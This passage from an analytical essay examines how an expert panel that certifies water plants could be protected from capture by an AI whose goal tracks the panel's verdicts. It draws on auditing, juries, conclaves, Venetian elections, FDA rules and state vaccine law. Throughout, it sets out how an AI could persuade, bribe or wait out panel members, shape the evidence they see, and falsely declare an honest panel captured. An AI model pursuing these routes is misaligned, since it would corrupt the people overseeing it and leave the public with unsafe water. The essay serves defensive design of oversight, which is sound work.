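Random selection works well against an AI that has influenced a small minority of the pool, but it fails once the pool as a whole has shifted, for example after years of selective grants. A larger panel then makes capture more likely, because it mirrors the pool more closely. An AI that helps decide who counts as a qualified toxicologist could also raise the captured share of the pool without persuading anyone.

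The main drawback of drawing panels at random is that they may lack the relevant expertise. If 2 percent of the pool has studied a particular by-product of disinfection, a randomly drawn panel of nine will include none of those specialists about 83 percent of the time (0.98^9). The designers could reserve a seat for a specialist, but in a pool of 1,000 the AI could then control that seat by influencing only 20 people.

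A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random assignment of auditors as part of a larger reform. Industrial plants there had hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Of 473 plants, 233 moved to a new system with randomly assigned auditors, fixed fees from a central fund and surprise checks on the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. According to 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of development programs, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. The plants also reduced their emissions. Because the reform changed several things at once, the experiment can't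 show how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

A lottery also stops protecting the panel once the AI learns the members' names, because it can then try to influence nine people instead of a thousand.

### How rotation changes the odds

Replacing the panel regularly gives the AI less time to influence each member. Suppose a new panel starts with no captured members, and each member has a 10 percent chance per year of being permanently captured. The chance of a captured majority is then about 0.1 percent after one year, 7 percent after three years and 83 percent after ten.

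Rotation can also help the AI if certificates are permanent and the AI can submit the same plant every year, because it then only has to wait for a favorable panel. Suppose 30 percent of the pool is captured and the designers draw a new panel every year. Each panel has about a 10 percent chance of a captured majority, so the chance that at least one of ten panels has one is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10).

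If two successive panels must both certify a plant, the chance that both have captured majorities is only about 1 percent. But requiring both also means that honest panels will reject more safe plants. In the earlier example of independent members who are each right 70 percent of the time, one panel certifies 90 percent of safe plants, but two in a row certify only 81 percent. The second panel has to judge the plant for itself, because the extra protection disappears if it follows the first.

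When certificates last one year, rotation spreads the risk of capture without changing its average. A standing panel drawn from the same pool has a 10 percent chance of starting with a captured majority, which could then affect all ten years. Annual panels have a captured majority in about one year in ten on average, and the next panel has a chance to notice the problem.

To stop the AI from shopping for a favorable panel, the designers could refuse repeat applications unless the plant or the evidence has changed. Somebody other than the AI would have to decide what counts as a change.

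### What happens when companies have to change auditors

Much of the evidence on rotation comes from the auditing of companies' accounts. An auditor who has worked with the same managers for years may trust them too much, while a new one may not know where to look for errors. Some countries require companies to change audit firms after a number of years, and others require only a new partner in charge.

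*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies. Rotation was beneficial in 43 of them, harmful in 41 and neutral in 33. The other 11 found different effects for changing firms and changing partners.

Many of these studies never observed compulsory rotation. American researchers often inferred its effects from how long companies had kept their audit firms, but a company that changes firms by choice may do so because of a dispute. Studies based on company records in Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Turkey, which have required companies to change firms, found that audit quality improved or stayed about the same. But in Indonesia and South Korea, it fell under such rules and improved after they ended.

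The evidence for a fresh look seems stronger for a new audit firm than for a new partner. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes research by Singer and Zhang in which misstatements in company accounts lasted about 18 percent longer after ten years with the same auditor than after one. Beyond ten years, more time made no significant difference. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) also reports European evidence in favor of changing firms. But *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz) found no evidence that American audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look.

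Research findings are also mixed on the European Union's audit reform, which took effect in 2016 and by default limits an audit firm to ten years with a listed company. EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* summarizes a 2026 study by Mnif and Bouassida, which found that audit quality improved after the reform as a whole, but that longer relationships between companies and auditors were associated with better audits.

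The drawbacks of rotation can be seen more closely in the Netherlands, where many companies changed audit firms early in anticipation of a national rule. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld, 2020) found that 74 of 114 listed companies changed firms at least once between 2012 and 2016. In its survey of auditors, companies, regulators and investors, 57 percent thought deficiencies were more likely in a new auditor's first year, and 18 percent disagreed. Two-thirds still wanted a limit on how long an auditor could stay.

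Audit quality may also fall in an auditor's last years. Dutch companies were less likely to issue a profit warning or write down assets in the outgoing auditor's final year, which may mean the auditor was pressing them less. De Jong and colleagues treat this result cautiously because their other indicators didn't show the same pattern. In Italy, an audit firm may serve for nine years but a partner for only seven, so at least one partner has a short term. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality for clients whose partner had the shorter term. They suggest that such partners have less reason to learn about the client.

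Companies pay their auditors, so a limit on an auditor's term also limits how much future income the auditor can lose by being strict. Members of a water panel have no such income to protect if the AI doesn't pay them. But rotation loses experience in both cases. One Dutch respondent estimated that an auditor needs three years to understand a client properly. If toxicologists need anything like that long, members of annual panels would be replaced before they had learned the work.

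Replacing three of the nine members each year would preserve some experience, but captured members could then pass their views on to newcomers. The AI would also stay while members came and went. After a few years, it might have the only complete record of why earlier panels refused certificates, and new members would have to ask it. European law requires outgoing auditors to prepare a file for their successors. Outgoing panel members or an independent secretary could do the same, though one Dutch respondent warned that too extensive a handover would undermine the fresh view that rotation is supposed to bring.

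### Three ways to seal a panel

A *sealed panel* is cut off from outside contact while it deliberates. Designers could use weaker or different forms of isolation, which stop different kinds of influence:

- **Hidden membership.** The AI doesn't know who the members are, so it can't tailor arguments to them or offer them jobs. It can still write reports that would persuade a typical toxicologist. It might also work out the names, for instance by noticing who has stopped publishing. Secrecy makes it harder for the public to check members' qualifications or hold them responsible.
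- **No outside contact.** Members can't receive messages from anyone, which stops the AI from using other people as messengers. Few experts can live like this for long, and they can't consult colleagues who know more about a question.
- **No contact with the AI.** Members live normally but don't talk to the system they are judging. This is cheap enough to continue for years, but the AI's arguments can still reach them through colleagues or articles. They also lose any honest corrections it could have offered.

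Juries show how hard it is to isolate a panel completely. Department of Justice Canada's *Steering Committee on Justice Efficiencies and Access to the Justice System* explains that courts originally shut jurors away without food and water to make them decide quickly. Courts now isolate jurors during deliberations because of the risk of outside influence. Some committee members wanted to review the rule because of its cost and the burden on jurors. They also had to consider the New Zealand Law Commission's observation that someone determined to influence a jury might not wait until it starts deliberating.

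New York once sequestered the jury in every criminal case, which cost about $4 million a year. Welty, in *Jury Sequestration*, couldn't recall any sequestered jury in North Carolina, where judges may also choose a partial version that lets jurors sleep at home. He cites a report that jurors tend to drop out of sequestered trials because of personal hardship. The same problem could leave a water panel with the toxicologists who have the fewest patients, students or young children, even if the designers drew names by lot.

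The Catholic Church has a much longer tradition of sealing off the people who elect a pope. After an election that began in 1268 and lasted almost three years, Pope Gregory X ordered that cardinals stay locked in together and get less food if they took too long. Cardinals now swear an oath of secrecy and give up their phones. In 2025, 133 of them elected Leo XIV on the second day.

The cardinals are isolated only after many of the important influences have had time to affect them. Pope Francis had appointed 108 of the 133 electors, and the cardinals had met daily before the doors closed. A member can also bring outside influence into the room. During the 1903 conclave, Cardinal Jan Puzyna announced that the Emperor of Austria objected to Cardinal Mariano Rampolla, an early favorite. Rampolla lost, though historians disagree about whether the objection decided the election. The new pope, Pius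 X, banned such vetoes.

### Electing the Doge of Venice

The Republic of Venice combined lots, votes and isolation to choose its head of state, the Doge. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, analyze the method, which Venice used with only minor changes from 1268 to 1797:

1. Lots reduced the Great Council, which had 480 eligible members in 1268, to 30 men and then to nine.
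2. The nine elected 40 men, each of whom needed at least seven approvals.
3. Lots reduced the 40 to twelve, who elected 25 with at least nine approvals each.
4. Lots reduced the 25 to nine, who elected 45 with at least seven approvals each.
5. Lots reduced the 45 to eleven, who elected 41 with at least nine approvals each.
6. The 41 elected the Doge, who needed at least 25 approvals.

No two members of the same family could serve in the same group. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, notes that Venice also sequestered the voters. A briber couldn't know in advance who the final 41 voters would be, and would have found it hard to reach them afterwards.

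The table compares three ways to decide an election between two factions when an attacker has corrupted part of a large electorate. The last column uses Mowbray and Gollmann's formula. It assumes that the corrupted voters all work together and everyone else supports a single rival.

| Corrupted share of voters | Attacker wins if everyone votes | If nine drawn by lot decide | If the Venetian method decides |
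|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| 30% | 0% | 10% | 19% |
| 40% | 0% | 27% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 73% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 98% | 93% |

When chance plays a part in the selection, a corrupted majority is no longer certain to win, although a corrupted minority sometimes can. Mowbray and Gollmann think this could be useful for groups of computers that have to elect a leader, because a virus that exploits a shared weakness might corrupt just over half of them. An argument that persuades 60 percent of toxicologists would pose a similar threat. But even the Venetian method would fail two times out of three in that case, and it does worse than a single draw when the captured share is small. Its extra rounds don't give a water panel a reason to copy it. Mowbray and Gollmann show that a version with three fewer rounds works almost identically, and they suspect that the complexity served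 partly to show the public that Venice took the election seriously.

They consider the person who drew the lots the easiest target. At first this was an appointed member of the council. From 1328 it was a boy, the first one an official saw when he left St Mark's Basilica after prayers. A faction could have trained a boy to cheat and placed him outside as the official came out. Modern designers can combine random numbers from several independent sources, so that the result is random if at least one source is. The AI should not control any of these sources.

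The method also rarely produced a Doge from a newer family. Of the 75 Doges elected this way, 70 came from families that already had seats on the Great Council in 1297, when Venice made it harder for new families to join.

### What isolation can't keep out

Someone still has to give a sealed panel its question and evidence. If the AI does this, isolation may even help it, because members can't ask outside colleagues what is missing. In the earlier example of a blood test that often misses kidney damage, the panel would certify the same 30 unsafe plants whether or not it was sealed. The designers could have an independent team prepare the question and evidence, and let a separate critic add to them.

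A sealed panel may also miss new facts. Suppose its members start a six-week session with a complete file on a solvent, and in the second week a laboratory discovers that the solvent reacts with chlorine to form something more dangerous. If nobody can tell the panel, it may certify plants that every toxicologist outside would now reject. But the AI might use any route for sending the panel news to mislead it. One compromise is to let members send written questions to an independent laboratory through a clerk and keep a public record of the answers. The clerk could also pass on important news, though whoever decides what counts as important would have some power over the verdict.

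Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, takes isolation to an extreme. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goal as whatever a specified process would conclude is valuable, instead of stating what is valuable. Christiano's process is a precisely specified calculation of what a simulated person would conclude after thinking in isolation, with vast amounts of time and computing power. The AI has to pursue whatever result the calculation would give. It can't bribe or replace the deliberator, because it can't change the result of a calculation any more than it can change the digits of pi. But the deliberator might choose to simulate the AI, and the AI's expected behavior could then affect the answer. The calculation would also take far too long to run, so the AI would have to estimate the result, and nobody could check its estimate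 directly. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he valued it as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

Designers can also exclude people who would gain from a particular verdict, or make them declare their interests. Votes by the committees that advise the FDA on new drugs provide evidence on whether such interests affect how members vote.

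*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* found that members with financial ties only to the company behind a drug tended to favor that company. The odds of a favorable vote were about five times as high for members who had served on advisory boards only for that company. If other members were evenly split, about 83 percent of those advisers would have voted for the drug. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no such bias. Companies may choose advisers who already like their drugs, so the difference doesn't prove that money changed anyone's vote.

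Other research found a weaker connection. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that conflicts were associated with slightly more votes for approval when measured narrowly, but significantly fewer when measured broadly. Members' characteristics, such as their expertise, explained votes better. Banning everyone with any tie might therefore exclude knowledgeable people without removing much bias. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, a legal research center, notes that people inside and outside the FDA have also warned that strict rules could make the agency's decisions worse.

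Strict conflict-of-interest rules can increase the risk of capture when influence doesn't involve money. Suppose an AI has won over 200 of 1,000 toxicologists just by briefing them, and 400 others have financial ties to water companies. Excluding those 400 raises the captured share of the pool from a fifth to a third. The chance of a captured majority on a randomly drawn panel of nine then rises from 2 to 14 percent. This example is unfavorable to the rule, which would help if the AI had mainly won over toxicologists with financial ties.

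Rules about panel members also don't cover everyone who speaks to the panel. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports an analysis of 1,481 public testimonies at FDA committee meetings over nine years. In 43 percent of them, the speaker disclosed a conflict of interest. The true share may be higher, because the FDA encourages disclosure but doesn't require it. An AI that can't get its allies onto a water panel might still fill the panel's public hearing with them.

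The FDA relies on a form in which committee members list their financial interests, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). A form for the water panel would also need to cover any dependence on the AI for grants, data or help with research. Members could also have worked with the AI for so long that they no longer notice its influence, which no form would reveal. The AI shouldn't check the forms, because it could search for trivial conflicts among its critics and ignore serious ones among its allies.

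### Which routes each safeguard blocks

The table assumes that each safeguard works as intended and that the designers use it alone.

| Safeguard | Choosing members | Changing the pool of experts | Persuading members | Bribes and job offers | Selecting evidence or wording questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Blocks it if the AI controls neither the list nor the draw | No | Stops targeting before the draw | Stops targeting before the draw | No |
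| Rotation | No | No | Limits slow persuasion | Limits long relationships | No, and new members may rely more on the AI's records |
| Hidden membership | No | No | Stops tailored arguments while the secret holds | Blocks them while the secret holds | No |
| No outside contact | No | No | Blocks it during deliberation | Blocks new offers during deliberation | No, unless others prepare the file |
| No contact with the AI | No | No | Blocks direct persuasion | Blocks direct offers | No, unless others prepare the file |
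| Conflict-of-interest rules | Excludes candidates with known ties | No | No | Limits those the rules cover | No |

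## Changing which authority the goal refers to

Any of these safeguards can fail, so designers also have to decide what the AI's goal should refer to if the AI may already have captured the panel. Many American states faced a similar question in 2025, when the health secretary replaced every member of ACIP, the vaccine committee that their laws relied on.

### How the states moved away from ACIP

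*Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law* (2025), by the association of state health officials (ASTHO), counts nearly 600 state and territorial statutes and regulations that cite the committee. These laws affect which vaccines schools require, insurers cover and pharmacists may give. Some followed the committee's recommendations closely. Alabama's school rules called for doses "according to the most recent version" of them, and New Mexico's school requirements had to "conform" to them.

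A law like Alabama's changes whenever the committee's recommendations do. *Dynamic Incorporation Of Foreign Law* examines a similar practice, in which one legislature adopts another's law along with all later changes to it. This saves work and can produce better rules, but the adopting legislature gives up some lawmaking power, and it gives up more if the decision is hard to reverse. The designers of a verdict-tracking goal make the same trade, and they give up more control than a legislature does if they can't edit the goal once the AI is running.

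By May 2026, 29 states and Washington, D.C., relied on a source other than ACIP and the CDC for at least one childhood vaccine, according to the state-by-state table in KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). Twenty-six of those states and D.C. did so for all childhood vaccines. KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026) gives the same total for the end of July, although its opening summary appears to count D.C. twice.

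Not all of these states rewrote their laws. *States Seek Policy Guidance Beyond ACIP Vaccine Recommendations* (Baker-White, 2025) sorts the bills that would do so into four kinds. Each has an equivalent for the water AI.

| Change to the law | Example | Equivalent goal for the water AI |
|---|---|---|
| Add other bodies | D.C. temporarily let pharmacists give vaccines recommended by ACIP or by medical organizations that its health department chose | Count a plant if the panel or another body certifies it |
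| Weaken "conform" to "consider" | Colorado's board of health sets school requirements after considering advice from ACIP and four medical societies | Treat the panel's verdict as evidence about the water |
| Substitute another body | Washington State removed ACIP from its statutes and let its health department issue recommendations | Count the plants that a different panel certifies |
| Fix an earlier version | Maryland required insurers to cover what ACIP recommended on December 31, 2024 | Count the plants that meet the panel's standard from a chosen date |

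Adding other bodies was the most common approach in the following year. The Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026) identifies 36 bills that loosened ties to ACIP. Of these, 21 kept the committee but added other bodies, ten removed it, and five used its recommendations as they stood on an earlier date.

### California's combination

California's AB 144, signed in September 2025, combined several of these approaches and changed more than 25 statutes. The City of San Francisco's *Resp Vax Policy Outreach and Communications* attributes the change to concerns that federal vaccine guidelines were becoming political and no longer followed the evidence.

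The California Legislature's *Health and Safety Code section 120164* (2025) sets the federal recommendations in effect on January 1, 2025 as the baseline. The state health department can change them after considering advice from medical societies, and it can adopt later ACIP recommendations that it considers sound. Its changes take effect on publication, without the state's usual rulemaking process.

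The California Department of Public Health (CDPH) has since replaced much of the baseline. It recommends the American Academy of Pediatrics schedule of January 26, 2026 for children and a family physicians' schedule of March 1, 2026 for adults. Because CDPH names dated versions, later changes by either society have no effect in California until CDPH adopts them.

The designers of the water system could similarly restore the panel's standards from before the suspected capture and let a second body update them one version at a time. An AI that captured an outside adviser would still need the second body to act on the advice, but one that captured the second body wouldn't need the adviser, because the second body only has to consider the adviser's recommendations.

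### Adding authorities

Adding authorities can make capture easier or harder, depending on how the goal combines their verdicts. If a legislature fears that a captured committee will withdraw vaccine recommendations, listing alternative bodies helps, because a vaccine still qualifies if another body recommends it. But alternatives would also help a water AI whose goal is to obtain certificates, because it would only have to win over the most persuadable body.

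Suppose three panels judge every plant, and the AI has a 10 percent chance of capturing each panel. A captured panel certifies every plant, while an honest panel certifies 90 percent of safe plants, as in the earlier example of nine members who are each right 70 percent of the time.

| Certificates required | Chance that captured panels can certify any plant, if the AI captures each independently | The same, if capturing one captures all three | Safe plants that honest panels certify, if they judge independently |
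|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27% | 10% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 3% | 10% | 97% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% | 73% |

Requiring two certificates gives much better protection than one panel and rejects few safe plants. But it adds no protection if the AI can influence all three panels through shared members, a shared funder or a shared database.

The states' substitutes for ACIP overlap. *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (Kates and Bell, 2026) found that most departing states, including two alliances that together cover 14 states and New York City, planned to follow the AAP. The AAP was also the medical society that the 36 bills named most often, in 22 of them. If somebody captured the AAP, many apparently separate authorities could change their recommendations together.

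The AAP and ACIP haven't always been independent of each other either. According to KFF, they merged their childhood vaccine schedules in 1995. Before designers count two water panels as separate, they should compare the panels' members, funders, laboratories and AI research tools.

### Treating verdicts as evidence

If "conform" is replaced with "consider", somebody must decide how much weight to give each verdict. In Colorado, the board of health does this for school vaccines. If the designers told the water AI to consider the panel's verdicts and appointed nobody else to weigh them, the AI would judge whether its own water was safe.

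It would also need to estimate how far it had influenced the panel. Suppose 60 percent of plants have safe water, and an honest panel certifies 90 percent of the safe plants and 10 percent of the unsafe ones. Let *c* be the probability that the AI has captured the panel, which would then certify everything. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a certified plant is safe is

0.6(0.9 + 0.1*c*) / [0.6(0.9 + 0.1*c*) + 0.4(0.1 + 0.9*c*)]

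| Probability of capture | Chance that a certified plant is safe | Chance that a refused plant is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 14% |
| 10% | 88% | 14% |
| 50% | 72% | 14% |
| 100% | 60% | The panel refuses none |

An AI should discount certificates from a panel it may have influenced but give refusals their full weight, because a panel it had captured would not have refused. Refusals would also become suspect if a rival who wanted them might have captured the panel. An AI could then exaggerate the rival's influence to make unwelcome verdicts look worthless.

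Estimating *c* is the hard part, because honest information also changes votes. An AI that attributes every change of mind to its own influence will ignore what the panel has learned, while one that assumes it had no improper influence will treat every certificate as though it came from an independent panel.

Comparing the panel with a second one that doesn't get the AI's briefings could help here too. Suppose both see the same data on 100 borderline plants. If the briefed panel certifies 80 and the other panel certifies 50 of those 80, the briefings probably account for most of the other 30. An outside laboratory could then test those 30. If 27 are safe, the briefings mostly helped the panel see something the other panel missed. If only five are safe, the AI should give much less weight to certificates that follow its briefings.

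To give the AI a reason to make this correction, the designers would have to score its estimates against the laboratory's results.

### Choosing a substitute

Someone has to choose the authority that replaces a captured one. Of the 36 state bills, 34 gave a role to the state health department or its head, according to the Association of Immunization Managers. This moves power away from a committee whose members a federal official appoints, but state health officials can also face political pressure.

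The *State Vaccine Legislative Template*, a model bill from the American College of Physicians (ACP), would limit that discretion. A state's health director could choose which organizations' vaccine advice counts, after considering their scientific rigor, openness, peer review and independence from commercial influence. The director would publish the list and review it at least every three years. A court could check the director's choices against the written criteria, but the criteria may miss new kinds of influence. For example, "commercial influence" might not cover an AI that gives experts free data and research help. The ACP also has a stake in the choice because it could be one of the organizations chosen, and 11 of the 36 bills name it.

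An honest substitute may still do a worse job. According to IDSA Reporter, Jason Goldman, a past president of the ACP, told an infectious disease conference that professional societies lacked the resources to replace a working ACIP. He called their recommendations a necessary "Band-Aid." States also can't replace ACIP in federal law, which since 1993 has let the committee decide which vaccines a national program provides to children.

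For the water system, the designers could name a reserve panel before launch. Nobody could then choose a convenient replacement during a dispute, but the AI would have years to influence the reserve members. It may be better to set only the selection method in advance, such as a lottery, and draw the names when the panel needs replacing. The lottery would still fail if the AI had shifted the opinions of most toxicologists.

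A vague rule would leave open which authority the goal refers to. For example, Maine's law on pharmacists refers to ACIP "or successor organization." If two panels both claimed to be the water panel's successor, the AI would gain by recognizing the more lenient one.

### Returning to an earlier version

An AI can't change what a panel decided last year, but a goal that refers to an old standard leaves out newer research. By autumn 2026, ACIP had not resolved questions about an extra early dose of measles vaccine during an outbreak or about updated advice on seasonal respiratory vaccines. A state that still followed ACIP's 2024 recommendations would not have found answers in them either.

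States can choose whether a reference includes later changes. The Wyoming Department of Health's immunization rules in the *Wyoming Administrative Code* exclude later editions of anything they incorporate. Maryland made a partial exception for pharmacists, who can give vaccines that ACIP first recommends after the fixed date. Under a similar exception for the water panel, stricter limits could take effect immediately, while looser ones would need an outside review. The AI would then gain nothing by making the panel stricter and would have to get past the reviewers to make it more lenient. Honest decisions to relax a limit would also take longer.

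The designers also need to choose the right date. The states could restore recommendations from before June 2025, when Kennedy replaced the committee, but gradual capture has no obvious starting point. If the AI has persuaded a panel to raise a limit by 5 percent fifteen times, restoring last year's standard undoes only the latest changes, while restoring the original would also undo any that were justified.

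Old standards still need interpretation. Suppose the panel once limited a solvent to 10 micrograms per liter, without saying whether this meant an annual average or a maximum. A plant with quarterly readings of 4, 6, 8 and 20 averages 9.5, so it meets the limit if it is an annual average but not if it is a maximum. If the AI interprets the limit, it can choose the average. Armstrong and colleagues note a similar problem in their example of a child who asks a parent for a career goal, where someone has to define "asking" and "parent".

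They also describe a way to learn from later verdicts without rewarding influence. Their AI pursues the goal that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the AI on. Similarly, a plant could count as safe if the panel would have certified it without the AI's influence. The AI would then gain nothing by changing the real members' minds. The main difficulty is that the AI has to estimate these hypothetical verdicts, and nobody can check its estimates against real votes. A panel without the AI would also lack the AI's honest data, so the designers would have to specify which of the AI's contributions to ignore.

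### Honest changes that look like capture

Before changing the authority, someone has to distinguish capture from an honest change of opinion. Suppose the AI sends the panel five years of data on a solvent and discusses the data with the members for months. They then vote nine to nil to double the limit, and more plants get certificates. The data may have convinced them, or the AI may have worn them down. Either way, they would sincerely defend the new limit.

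Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem involving one person. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. She would make the same request whether she had reconsidered her priorities or the assistant had soothed her worries about her health to make her easier to please.

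The direction of a panel's changes is also weak evidence of capture, because a panel that sets cautious limits when little is known may loosen most of them as more is learned. Such a panel might loosen limits in 18 of its last 20 revisions, even though a fair coin would give 18 or more heads in 20 tosses only about once in 5,000 attempts. Comparing the panel's revisions with those of foreign panels that have no contact with the AI would be more informative, provided the foreign panels don't rely on research that the AI has influenced.

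A rule for replacing an authority could respond to changes in its verdicts or to faults in its procedure. A Colorado law lets the insurance commissioner restore the recommendations of January 2025 if ACIP's recommendations "are repealed, modified, or otherwise no longer in effect." The law covers honest revisions as well as those made by a captured panel, and the commissioner decides whether to act. The federal judge who suspended the new ACIP members instead considered whether their experience and selection met legal requirements. That approach wouldn't block honest changes, but it would miss an AI that influenced a panel without breaking its procedural rules.

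### Who declares capture

Each side in the vaccine dispute accused the other of making ACIP serve the wrong interests. Kennedy said the old committee had served industry, and CPR News' *Colorado’s new law protects vaccine recommendations from RFK Jr.’s CDC overhaul* (2025) reports that he described replacing it as restoring public trust. Colorado's legislators started preparing for changes to the committee before he removed its members, and they passed their bill along party lines.

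By May 2026, all 25 jurisdictions that KFF lists as having Democratic leaders had moved away from ACIP for at least one vaccine, compared with five of the 26 that had Republican governors. This suggests that politics strongly affected who thought the committee should lose its authority, though it doesn't show which side was right. Anyone with the power to declare experts captured can also use that power to remove experts they disagree with.

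The same problem would arise if the water AI could declare its panel captured. Suppose an honest panel tightens a limit and would now certify only 60 plants instead of 95, while a reserve panel would certify all 95. An AI with a verdict-tracking goal gains 35 certificates by calling the honest panel captured. Armstrong and colleagues call a process for learning a goal "riggable" if the agent's choices affect which goal it should expect to end up with. A rule that lets the AI dismiss its panel is riggable because the dismissal changes whose verdicts the goal refers to.

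An AI with a subject-tracking goal could also make the wrong decision. If it is sure that a solvent is harmless, it may attribute every disagreement to corruption and dismiss the people who could have corrected it. Herrmann and colleagues find that handing an agent every decision is rational only if its values are almost the same as one's own, while handing over particular kinds of decision can be rational even if their values differ considerably. Letting the AI choose the authority requires a great deal of trust because the choice affects every later verdict. Letting it report evidence of capture requires much less, as long as people can check the evidence and look for more.

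If the panel decides by majority whether the AI has captured it, a captured majority and an honest one will both say no. A low threshold for outside review would help. For example, if any two of the nine members could demand a review, the AI would have to keep at least eight of them quiet. Suppose each honest member independently has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm each year. Letting one member demand a review would lead to an unnecessary review in about 37 percent of years, while requiring two would reduce this to about 7 percent.

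A third body could judge the accusation, but the AI would then have a reason to capture that body too. Giving that body less power would reduce the incentive. If the body can only order a fresh verdict from a randomly drawn panel, the AI gains much less by capturing it than if the body can choose the replacements.

| Who declares capture | What can happen after a false alarm | Why capture may go unnoticed |
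|---|---|---|
| The AI | It replaces honest experts who refused certificates | It gains nothing by reporting a lenient panel |
| The panel | Honest members reject the accusation and keep working | Captured members reject the accusation too |
| A third body | It removes honest experts or leaves the panel unable to vote | It lacks evidence, or the AI has influenced it |

Even an honest third body will make mistakes. Suppose the AI has captured the panel in 5 percent of the years the body examines. If the body detects 80 percent of captures and wrongly accuses 10 percent of honest panels, only about 30 percent of its accusations will be correct (0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30). Replacing the panel after every accusation would therefore usually remove an honest panel.

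The first response should be easy to reverse, such as a temporary change with an expiry date. In 2025 New Mexico stopped using ACIP's recommendations for school vaccines. The change was due to expire in July 2026, but lawmakers later removed the expiry date. An expiry date limits the damage from a false alarm, but it can return power to a captured authority if nobody acts in time.

The interim rule should also not reward the AI for causing a review. If certificates stay valid during the review, the AI gains from a false alarm whenever the panel is about to withdraw some. The designers could instead apply the stricter of the old and new limits, so that an alarm never makes a certificate easier to get. But a stricter limit isn't always safer, because a lower limit on disinfection by-products might lead plants to disinfect less, leaving more germs in the water. The designers would therefore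 need to choose the safer interim standard for each contaminant before a dispute begins.
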